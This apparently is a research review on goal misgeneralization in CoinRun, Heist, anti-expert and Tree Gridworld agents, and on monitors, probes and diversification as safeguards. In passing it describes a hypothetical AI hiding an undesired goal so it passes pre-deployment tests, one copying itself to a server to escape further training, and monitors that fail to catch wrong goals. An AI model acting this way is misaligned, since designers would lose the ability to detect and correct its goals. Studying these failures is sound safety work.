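Whether a network "represents" the cheese can mean several things. The network *encodes* the cheese's location if someone can recover it from the activations. It *uses* the location if changing those activations changes what the mouse does. For the purposes of a trigger, the location is *monitorable* if a monitor would pick it out without anyone specifying beforehand that cheese was important.

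There is good evidence that the 5×5 network both encodes the cheese's location and uses it. The strongest evidence of use comes from the swaps between mazes, because they insert values that the network produces on real mazes. An edit such as +5.5 is weaker evidence, since a network may respond to an artificial value in ways that play no part in its normal behaviour. Using the location did not always lead the agent to the cheese, because in many mazes its tendency to head for the corner was stronger.

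None of these experiments shows that a monitor could detect the cheese's location. The researchers found the channels by removing the cheese, which they chose because they already knew it was the intended goal. A detector built without that knowledge would have to pick out a few unusual values among 32,768, while many of the others changed with the walls of each new maze. It might work better if it tracked each value's normal range separately, because channel 55 would seldom have peaked in the lower left during training. Mini and colleagues didn't test such a detector.

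If this monitor worked, the misplaced peak would appear on the first step, before the decision square, because the mouse sees the whole maze from the start. But the alarm would go off whenever the cheese was outside the training region, including the 71.4% of cases in which the mouse was going to reach it anyway. To catch only the failures, the monitor would also need the mouse's direction, as a coin monitor would, and the designers would have to label the channels for cheese and for "go up" or "go right" beforehand.

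The maze results also don't refute the inference by Trinh and colleagues that the coin agent doesn't represent the coin. The coin was always beside the end wall in training, so the most similar maze network is the one trained with the cheese always in the corner, but Mini and colleagues searched for cheese channels in the 5×5 network. Trinh and colleagues also took the coin agent's features from its penultimate layer, whereas the cheese channels are about halfway through the maze network. A useful next experiment would be to take the network trained with the cheese always in the corner and compare its activations with and without the cheese. If some channels still tracked the cheese, that would show that a network can encode an object that training never required it to distinguish from its surroundings, and the coin might be encoded too.

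### Probes on an agent that collects keys

Channels as easy to read as the cheese channels may be unusual. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a forum post based on a master's thesis, examines an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. When the researchers removed the locks, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. This looks like goal misgeneralization, with collecting keys as the proxy goal, though the post doesn't present it that way.

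The researchers found that the objects shared the same channels instead of each having its own, and that how strongly the channels responded depended on which object the agent was pursuing. To check whether these channels mixed separate signals together, they trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The new features responded to several objects in the same way. A probe could identify the agent's current target very accurately, but someone looking for a "gem channel" by eye would not have found one.

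The probe's accuracy fell from 99.3% in the third convolutional layer to 76.8% in the second of the three fully connected layers that follow, and to 20.4%, no better than chance, in the last layer. Probes for the direction of the next move did best in the second fully connected layer, at 67.3%. The network seems to identify a target first and then convert it into a direction, gradually losing information about the target.

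A probe can fail even when a layer contains relevant information. A probe on the whole first convolutional layer identified the target only 20% of the time, although several individual channels there detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. The whole-layer probe failed to combine this information. The type of probe can also matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model on a grid encodes its own position and the goal's only non-linearly, so a linear probe might miss them.

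The Heist experiments also show how easily an edit can be over-interpreted. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. The researchers can't be sure that this edit works through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target. Most of their edits to single locations needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. They had stronger evidence from setting activations to zero, a normal value, in the parts of the maze they wanted the agent to avoid. In their tests, the agent then always went to the part they had left unchanged.

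A probe like this might give a useful warning if it stayed accurate in levels without locks. In those levels, a readout of "the target is the blue key" would reveal the wrong goal before the agent had moved far. The probe would still need to be paired with a rule that keys are pointless without locks. Brown and Young's agents would be good for testing such probes more widely, because the researchers know each agent's training history and which objects it prefers.

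### A policy that can be read

Another approach is to make the policy simple enough that people can directly read what it encodes. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, train policies in the form of decision trees. A decision tree maps an observation to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature of the observation. If no test uses the goal's position, that position can't affect the action.

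Trees are hard to train by gradient descent because a yes-or-no answer doesn't change smoothly. The method, SYMPOL, uses the exact answers when the agent acts but treats them as smooth when calculating how to adjust the tree. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since nobody needs to read it to see how the agent chooses actions.

Marton and colleagues tested SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. The agent sees only the 3×3 squares around it. It solved the training grid reliably, but its decision tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to go to the goal. The researchers could see this in the tree before they changed the environment, so they did not need an uncertainty signal to find it.

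When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree suggested it would. They call this goal misgeneralization, but the stuck agent isn't competently pursuing another goal. Under the definitions of Langosco and colleagues or Shah and colleagues, this may be closer to a capability failure. Either way, the tree showed that a check for the goal was missing. After retraining with random positions, the new tree included checks for the goal, and the agent solved the altered grids.

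The tree has to be the policy that runs. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In Marton and colleagues' tests, the fitted trees earned less reward than the networks they came from, by more than 2.5 standard deviations. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that includes the same DistShift case, also notes that a fitted tree isn't guaranteed to match the policy.

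A policy this readable has to be small. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average after the researchers removed redundant branches. On simple grids, the small size did little harm to performance. The tree scored 0.939 on DistShift, compared with 0.951 for a neural network, and 0.953 on one of the other lava grids, compared with 0.760. On Lunar Lander, where the agent must control a spacecraft's descent, the tree scored −57 and the network 241.

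*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) proves that every maze has an optimal decision-tree policy whose depth, for a fixed number of dimensions, grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles. Such a tree is built for one maze with one goal. It maps each position to a direction and doesn't need the goal's location as an input, so it would also fail if the goal moved.

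The mouse has to solve unfamiliar mazes from a 64×64 colour image, using a network with 3.5 million parameters. A decision tree for the same task would receive 12,288 colour values instead of a list of objects and their positions. It would split on the brightness of single pixels, and even if someone could keep the tree small, a reader would struggle to tell which splits, if any, were about the cheese.

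## The agent that keeps following a bad guide while losing reward

The coin agent chose each move from a single frame and received no information about its reward, so it could not notice its mistake. In another well-known case of goal misgeneralization, the agent has a memory and observes its own reward. Bhoopchand, Brownfield, Collister and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it while it lost reward.

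### How the agent learned to follow

The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape containing several spheres. Each episode randomly sets a new correct order for entering them, and the reverse order is equally good. The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1, and so does each correct one after it. A wrong sphere earns −1, and the agent must then continue as if it had just entered its first sphere. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

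The agent's partner in training was an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order. The bot disappeared and reappeared during episodes, so the agent had to remember the bot's route as well as follow it. The researchers also trained the network to predict its partner's position, because agents trained without this failed to learn from the expert. Since the expert never chose a wrong order, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" earned the same reward.

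The agent learned to follow the expert faithfully. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that, in 1,000 trials, its completed circuits always went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent couldn't solve the task without a partner.

Shah and colleagues found that the agent scored about as well as the expert when paired with one, but far worse than a random policy when paired with an anti-expert. The reward rules make this possible. With five spheres, a random agent picks each next sphere from the other four. After its first sphere or a mistake, two of the four are right, so it breaks even on average. After a correct move, which fixes the direction, only one of the four is right, so it loses half a point on average. In the long run, it makes 60% of its moves after a mistake and 40% after a correct move, for an average of −0.2 points per sphere. An agent that follows a guide that is always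 wrong loses a full point at every sphere after the first.

### A signal the policy received and did not act on

Two episodes that Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted count against the explanation that the agent stays with the anti-expert because it can't find the right order alone. In both, the bot showed a correct route for 900 steps. In the first, the bot then disappeared, and the agent continued on the correct route from memory. In the second, the bot switched to a wrong route and the agent followed it, even though it had spent half the episode earning reward on the right route and, as the first episode shows, could have kept to it. In a third episode, the bot showed a wrong route and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone.

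The policy therefore received evidence of the error and did not change its behaviour. How far that evidence got into the network is less clear. The researchers found a unit in the agent's memory, which they call a goal neuron, that is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. They identified it by how much activity varied over an episode, so other units may well distinguish gains from losses. A probe trained to read the latest reward from the agent's memory would show whether any do.

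The same kind of network can learn to use reward as evidence. In a separate training run, Bhoopchand and colleagues kept the task easy throughout, with four spheres in a small, flat world. The agent learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to try different orders of visiting the spheres and use the rewards to find a correct one. By then it no longer needed the bot and visited the spheres more efficiently than the bot did. When the researchers instead enlarged the world as the agent improved, the agent never reached this last stage. It is not known whether an agent that had reached it would abandon an anti-expert.

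Bhoopchand and colleagues find the failure unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so losing a point was never a reason to distrust the partner. As the usual reply to the argument predicts, the change to a bad guide was detectable in the agent's own input. It was even obvious there, but it had no effect because training had not connected it to the choice of whom to follow.

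### Which alarms would fire

A few lines of code outside the policy could have made that connection. If the guide was wrong from the start, a monitor that halted the agent at the first negative reward would do so at the second sphere, since the first sphere always earns a point. Because agents occasionally make mistakes, especially after an expert has disappeared, designers might prefer to wait for two losses in a row, though the agent would then lose one more point.

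The monitor works because the simulator knows the right order and scores every visit. A system in use seldom has such scoring, and it can be hard to say even afterwards what the reward would have been. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post by the team behind the anti-expert test, describes InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It would still advise a user on how to rob a grocery store. The raters' instructions put helpfulness first, so such answers might have earned high ratings, even though they look like the result of a wrong goal. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have scored them high and others low. If so, a monitor based on predicted ratings would have had no clear loss to detect.

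Without the reward, the anti-expert would be almost impossible to detect. The right order changes from game to game, and with five spheres a guide can make every step wrong and still visit all five in a regular circuit, just as an expert would in a different game. An anomaly detector that examined only the scene and the guide's movements would find nothing unusual, however good it was. In the coin example, such a detector could at least have noticed that the coin was in an unusual place.

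When Shah and colleagues turned this same agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. The table lists the alarms one would expect in each case, inferred from the agent's behavior rather than measured.

| Trigger | Upside-down input | Anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score on the scene | Fires at once | Silent |
| Action uncertainty | May fire | Probably silent |
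| Time since the last sphere | Fires after a delay | Silent |
| Negative reward | Silent if the agent reaches no spheres | Fires at the first wrong sphere |

Action uncertainty is the hardest of these to predict. The agent sets five continuous controls, such as turning and jumping, so its uncertainty is the spread of the values it might choose. A stuck agent could have a wide spread, or a narrow one if it pushes confidently against the edge of the map. The last two triggers distinguish the failures better. An agent that reaches no spheres has probably lost its skill, while one that reaches them on schedule but loses a point at each has kept the skill and is using it for a different goal.

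The distinction also affects which fallback is needed. An agent that can't navigate needs someone else to take control, but an agent following an anti-expert could end its losses just by stopping. If it had already seen the right route, it could return to that route.

### A model that asks "What's 6?"

Some safeguards rely on the system to decide when to ask for help. That decision is then learned behaviour and can also misgeneralize. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and could ask the user for the value of any unknown. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher's weights didn't change, so these examples were all the training it had for the task.

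Gopher handled new expressions with one unknown or three, so it had not merely learned to ask two questions. But it always asked at least one, even when an expression contained only numbers, in which case it asked something like "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something, then answer" equally well, because all of them had something missing.

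A redundant question wastes a little of the user's time. It is a more serious problem for safeguards, because a designer who treats a model's questions as its uncertainty signal would get a false alarm here, when the model had everything it needed. The opposite error seems just as possible. Ten examples with nothing missing might teach a model to answer at once, and it might then invent a value for an unknown when it ought to ask. Gopher dates from 2021, so this test doesn't show how well current language models judge when to ask.

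Gopher might only have copied the format of the examples, in which a question always came before the answer. Shah and colleagues' definition would still apply, because it requires only that the behaviour fit some other goal. How the team found the case matters more for judging how strong the evidence is. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, they wanted a task in which a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake, and this one worked immediately.

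Other ideas didn't work. The team suspected that a model used to summarizing news would make up facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it generally behaved oddly and didn't seem to be competently pursuing a wrong goal. So the arithmetic case shows that asking questions can misgeneralize, but not how often. The anti-expert case is better evidence that the problem arises without anyone trying to produce it, because the team found it in an agent built for another purpose.

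### A change the agent brings about itself

In Tree Gridworld, another of the team's examples, the agent causes the change in its environment by getting better at its task, whereas the switch from expert to anti-expert is sudden and made by someone else. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees and never stops learning. It learns to chop as fast as possible and drives the trees extinct, although it would earn more in the long run by chopping at a sustainable rate.

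An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose a forest has 100 trees and grows back five a day as long as any are standing. An unskilled agent that chops four a day does no damage, and chopping faster earns it more reward. Once it can chop eight a day, the forest shrinks by three trees a day and is gone in about 33 days. Throughout that time, the agent earns twice what it earned as a beginner. A monitor for falling reward would have detected the anti-expert immediately, but here it would trigger only after the last tree was gone.

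An anomaly detector might do no better if designers kept updating it with recent experience, because the forest changes little from one day to the next. A detector that compared the forest with its original state would eventually raise an alarm, but the number of trees left by then would depend on its threshold. In the team's version, the trees slowly return and the agent recovers. The post notes that with a small change to the rules, neither the trees nor the agent's reward would ever return.

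The example is also a reply to the suggestion that goal misgeneralization would disappear if systems never stopped learning. The post argues that whenever a system acts, its current situation is a test and everything before it was training. Further learning can correct a wrong goal only if the system's actions allow that learning to happen. A more capable system might prevent it, for instance by copying itself to a server where it would not be trained further.

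### What might prevent it

More varied training is the most direct remedy, and Shah and colleagues give two examples where it worked. A CoinRun agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get the coin wherever it was. In another game, agents collect apples, avoid monsters and can pick up shields to protect themselves. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, while one trained on episodes of 100 steps switched almost entirely to apples. The longer episodes presumably gave the second agent more experience of a world without monsters, where shields are useless.

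Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a variety of experts, including clumsy ones and ones with different objectives. They hypothesize that the agent might then learn whom to follow and when to explore alone. Like displacing the coins, this approach depends on designers suspecting the problem beforehand.

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues also propose interpretability, which means working out what a network is doing from its internals, and recursive evaluation, in which AI systems help people assess other AI systems. They describe a possible future system that would be much harder to assess because it has an undesired goal but knows that its designers will penalize it for showing this. In training it behaves exactly like a system with the intended goal, so both would pass behavioural tests before deployment. They also leave open how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.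 *More examples of goal misgeneralization* expects failures to become harder to classify as systems grow more complex, partly because it will be harder to establish what training rewarded.

The remedy closest to the argument about triggers is for the system to stay uncertain about its goal, which Shah and colleagues also discuss. The anti-expert would be an easy test for such a learner. Suppose it ends training 99% sure that following its partner earns reward, and assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that only the order matters and this partner has it wrong. A follower would lose a point at one sphere in a hundred under the first hypothesis, because of its own mistakes, and at every sphere under the second. By Bayes' rule, a single lost point brings the odds from 99 to 1 down to about even, and a second makes the learner about 99% sure that it should stop following.

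So this learner would lose only two points even if it strongly believed in the wrong goal, whereas the corridor agent got no evidence about its goal until it had reached the wrong end. But the calculation assumes that the learner still assigns the alternative a 1% probability when training ends, and that its actions depend on that belief. Training with perfect experts provides neither, because the reward is the same whether the network keeps the alternative or discards it. Designers would therefore have to build the uncertainty in.

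## Learners built to keep several goals in play

In the corridor, a learner that kept both goals in play would have triggered the alarm before its first step, but ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping both. Researchers have tried several ways to build alternative goals into a learner. How well these work depends largely on where the alternative goals come from, because a learner can only weigh goals that something has supplied.

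### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a mobile robot. She is thinking of maps with dirt paths, grass and a target, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function doesn't penalize it. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

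The proposed robot treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, given the maps she had in mind when she wrote it. A function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should consider it just as likely to be what she meant.

In the formal version, a reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain, and a path earns the weighted sum of its features. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the paths that a robot following w̃ takes in training. The probability that w is what she really wants is then

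P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing her function. The exponential is large if the behaviour her function produces in training is good by the standard of w, and β represents how reliable she is as a designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every function she could have written, which corrects for values of w that would make almost any behaviour look good.

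No training path crosses lava, so the weight on lava multiplies zero in the exponential and in every term of Z(w). The weight therefore has no effect on the result, and the robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't change.

The robot's plans also have to reflect this uncertainty. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. A direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes eight. The robot considers it equally likely that lava is worth −20, 0 or +20 points. The direct route is then worth −14, 6 or 26 points, an average of 6, and the detour is always worth 2. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample candidate reward functions and choose the path that does best under the least favourable one, which here is the detour.

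Finding the worst case also requires a zero point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the starting position counts as zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly, which acts as a built-in stop. In the team's tests, however, comparing each path with the average behaviour from training worked better.

One experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" comes close to goal misgeneralization. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training, so a reward based on either one fits equally well. In deployment, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava, while a cautious one goes to a target that both sensors recognize. This works only if such a target exists. In a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved away from the end wall,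 no single spot satisfies both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall.

The method avoided lava reliably when the robot had a simple indicator for each type of terrain. It did nearly as well when each square was described by a list of 50 numbers with no indicator for lava, as long as Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. This was partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls the results promising for toy problems, which seems about right.

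The robot can be uncertain only about rewards it can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that encodes terrain by its colour values, where no weighting of red, green and blue may come close to what Alice wants. They also note that worst-case planning avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", along with bad ones, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea, but its method still needs a prior over the possible true rewards and a workable way to update it.

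Alice's problem also differs from the coin agent's, because she wrote the wrong reward, whereas the coin agent learned the wrong goal from a correct one. The same reasoning applies to both, since the training rewards are evidence that fits the coin and the wall equally well. But Alice's robot plans with an explicit reward function, which designers can replace with a range of candidates. A network that learns its own rule from examples needs a different method.

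### Ensembles trained to disagree

An ordinary ensemble doesn't provide alternative goals, because its members tend to learn the same proxy. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, attribute this to a bias towards simple features, which separate training runs share. In their example, every training photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every photograph of a camel has sand. A network can get every label right using only the background, which is just as easy to learn from a new random start. Every member of the ensemble may then label a cow in the desert as a camel.

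Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, make the second network differ on purpose. They train the first in the normal way. The second then minimizes its error on the training data plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on new, unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty for each new image is

A = −log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the first network's probabilities for the two classes, and q₁ and q₂ are the second's. If both networks give "camel" a probability of 0.98 for the desert cow, the sum in brackets is 0.039 and the penalty is 3.2. If the second network gives "cow" 0.98, the penalty is 0.04. Getting the training images wrong would raise the other part of the loss, so the second network does best by finding another feature that fits them, such as the shape of the animal.

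Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with each digit always in its own colour during training and in a random colour during testing. Ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The better of two networks trained to disagree on unlabelled images reached 90.2%. It did as well when those images showed only digits absent from both training and testing.

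The gains varied more on other data. On photographs of cars and trucks, each joined to a digit that also revealed the answer, accuracy rose from 50% to 73.3%, but only to 58% when the unlabelled images showed neither cars nor trucks. On tumour images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. It hardly changed on images of household objects.

Lee and colleagues train separate output layers, or heads, on one shared network. They object to simply rewarding disagreement between heads, because a head that gives the opposite answer to a background classifier on every new image still relies on the background. They instead penalize mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. It is zero when the answers are independent, which for two equally common classes means that the heads agree about half the time. Afterwards, a person labels a few of the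 images on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

The experiment used bird photographs, and the training set showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. The scores are accuracy on the group classified least accurately, which might be water birds on land. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and the diversified pair scored 82.4%. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble gave only 36%, because neither member had learned to use the bird itself.

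For a trigger, the effect of diversification on confidence matters more than its effect on accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues trained an ordinary ensemble and a diversified one, each with four models, on five classes of small photographs, then showed them photographs from a different collection. The ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9. Most of the diversified ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7, so a trigger set at that level would have fired on most of the unfamiliar images. Diversification reduced accuracy on the familiar classes only slightly, from 92% to 91.2%.

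This confidence result depends on which unlabelled data is used. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice can introduce a new shortcut if telling the new images from the training images is easier than learning a second feature. The second network could then use the background in the usual way on training images and reverse its answer on all other images. This "grue" rule would produce plenty of disagreement without adding the intended hypothesis.

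Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods with different mixtures of unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues' method worked best when the proxy was wrong for every unlabelled image, because its penalty favours total disagreement. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the proxy was wrong for half of them, because its penalty favours independence. Accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points when a method was used away from its best mixture, and by up to 20 with the second-best network design or pretraining. Designers can't easily check the mixture in advance, because they would need to know both the proxy and the right answers.

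Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful gain from training more than two hypotheses. If neither hypothesis is right, the selection stage can't supply the right one.

These methods would also be hard to apply to CoinRun because few frames help distinguish the two goals. Consider a network that predicts from each frame whether the agent has just earned a reward. In a run of 100 frames, perhaps one shows the agent touching the coin and one shows it reaching the wall. For the other 98, the network would make the same prediction whether it had learned that the coin or the wall earns the reward. Both methods drop to chance accuracy as this overlap approaches 100%, so designers would probably have to pick out the informative frames or give them extra weight.

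These requirements are still weaker than those of regret-based training, which needs a reliable reward in levels where the goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers who can't reach any such levels before deployment may need different assumptions. Diversification also needs examples from the new setting, but they don't need labels until the final choice between hypotheses.

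### Two hypotheses about the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied diversification to the coin agent itself, using a method called ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). They believed they were the first to use diversification in reinforcement learning.

They first trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. This small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, and the team saw the agent run past coins.

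The ACE agent learned from the same kind of training levels, where it recorded which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly to the right and receiving no reward information. It saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level, at most 2,500 steps in total. Each record contained the last two frames, to show movement, and a grey bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.

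The algorithm compared these unlabelled records with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end, and the other for getting the coin. The system could show a person a high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which deserved the reward. The person chose the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on displaced-coin levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

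| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human answer | 71.70% |

The third agent, which the team calls "prudent", maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. Keeping both goals gained about six percentage points over the standard agent, and the single human answer added about six more. With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels would account for only a few tenths of a point. But Armstrong and colleagues give one score for each agent and don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

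Averaging over candidate rewards is not always safe. It worked for the prudent agent because neither candidate reward penalized success at the other goal, but in the lava example it sent the robot into the lava.

The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It's unclear how many of those misses came from pursuing the wrong goal, because the comparison doesn't include an agent trained with the true reward on the same levels. These scores also aren't comparable with those from the mentor experiments, where an unaided agent already got the coin in roughly 82% of levels.

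People made several of the choices that led to this result. They gave the agent access to levels in which the two goals diverged, and the rule of moving mainly to the right would have taken it past many coins. They also decided how to represent each situation and selected the final goal. Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent will eventually be able to select the goal itself, but they leave this for later papers.

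ACE is proprietary and how it finds its two hypotheses is not public, so other teams can't repeat the experiment from the published description. There appears to be no independent replication, and two of the researchers, Armstrong and Gorman, were at Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. The result is encouraging as a demonstration, but Benoit and colleagues' findings are a reason to test ACE on a game and unlabelled levels chosen by someone else.

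The timing also limits ACE's value as a safeguard. It identified the ambiguity after 50 exploratory runs, before anyone had told the agent which goal was right. Exploring before knowing the right goal is harmless in CoinRun, but it would be dangerous if a wrong move could do permanent damage.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the case in which mistakes are permanent. At each step, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action, or at least the one the mentor would take. The payoff for a step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its overall score is their product. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them,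 so a low average rate of mistakes isn't enough.

The paper first proves that the problem cannot be solved without further assumptions. If an agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, then in some situations it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections in which the right actions are unrelated. An agent that seldom asks has no information about most sections and must guess, and the risk from its wrong guesses compounds.

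The positive result assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a known class, and that the class is simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm assigns a weight to each policy in the class, or in a smaller set that approximates it. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. On the other steps, it samples a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest recorded input where the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If that input is too far from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

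So the algorithm keeps many policies in play and also checks for unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's while the share of steps with a question approaches zero. The speed depends on n, the number of values that describe an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in the agent's chance of survival shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T steps, and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, these terms are:

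| Values per input | Shortfall term | Questions as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

These aren't predictions, because the constants matter, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values.

The check for unfamiliar inputs relies on an assumption called local generalization. It says that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let x be the current input, x′ an earlier one, and m(x) the mentor's action for x. With μ for the payoff, the assumption is

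|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some fixed number L. If the two inputs are close, borrowing the earlier answer can cost only a little.

### The assumption applied to a moved coin

Suppose a coin covers 16 pixels of a 64×64 frame, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Moving the coin changes the 16 pixels it used to cover and the 16 it now covers, which is 96 colour values at three per pixel. If each value changes by 0.5, the distance between the two frames is √(96 × 0.25), or about 4.9. A harmless change can produce a larger distance, as with the repainted corridor floor. Repainting the whole background so faintly that each value changes by 0.1 gives a distance of about 11.

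The moved coin technically doesn't violate the assumption. Payoffs differ by at most 1, and on a screen with 256 levels of brightness, two different frames are at least 1/255 apart, so an L of 255 satisfies the inequality in any game. But a large L allows nearby frames to require different actions, and the bound on the agent's shortfall grows in proportion to L.

The moved coin already makes L too large to be useful. Suppose that in one version of the game, the move that was right in training is certain to be fatal at a decisive frame because the coin is elsewhere. Then L must be at least 1/4.9, or about 0.2. To keep the risk from a borrowed answer below 1%, the agent could borrow only between frames less than 0.05 apart. Changing one colour value by 0.1 would exceed that limit, so the agent would have to ask about nearly every frame.

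Plaut and colleagues reply that the inputs need not be pixels. The assumption only has to hold for some way of describing a situation, and the agent doesn't have to know which. If the description records where the coin is relative to the agent, a coin behind it would be far from a coin ahead. Fresh paint would change nothing in that description, so a small L would be enough.

However, the algorithm must still measure distances in that description. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an anomaly detector's score could replace the distance. On the displaced coin, the detectors researchers have tried did no better than asking for help at random. The guarantee therefore depends on detecting unfamiliar situations, which the coin agent's safeguards failed to do.

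The algorithm's random questions are more promising for this failure because they don't depend on anything looking unusual. With a single value per input and a million steps, the algorithm asks a random question on about a tenth of steps. Some of these questions would come near the coin, where the mentor's answer contradicts "go right". This fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that random requests for help were better timed than requests based on action uncertainty.

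The algorithm learns slowly from these answers, though. With the same settings and a simple class of policies, each contradiction lowers a policy's weight by only about 0.7%. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 against "go right" would take about 650 contradictions, whereas a Bayesian learner following the anti-expert could switch after two lost points. The steps are smaller because the algorithm's guarantee has to hold even for very unfavourable sequences of inputs. The designers also have to include a coin-seeking policy in the class from the start.

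### The argument from scientific competence

A capable enough system might come up with the alternative goals by itself. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, a forum post, argues for a version of this claim. The post starts from the view that an AI system is unlikely to threaten humanity's survival unless it can do scientific research, and it sets aside systems that are dangerous only because they can manipulate people.

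A competent researcher has to hold conflicting hypotheses at once, shift belief between them as evidence arrives, and find experiments that need few resources to tell them apart. Researchers must also recognize when they are using a model outside the range where it works. According to the post, a system that misjudges what people want in a new situation is using its model of human preferences outside that range without recognizing it. A system that can't avoid such mistakes will be bad at science and therefore less dangerous, while one that can will treat its model of human preferences with the same caution as its other models.

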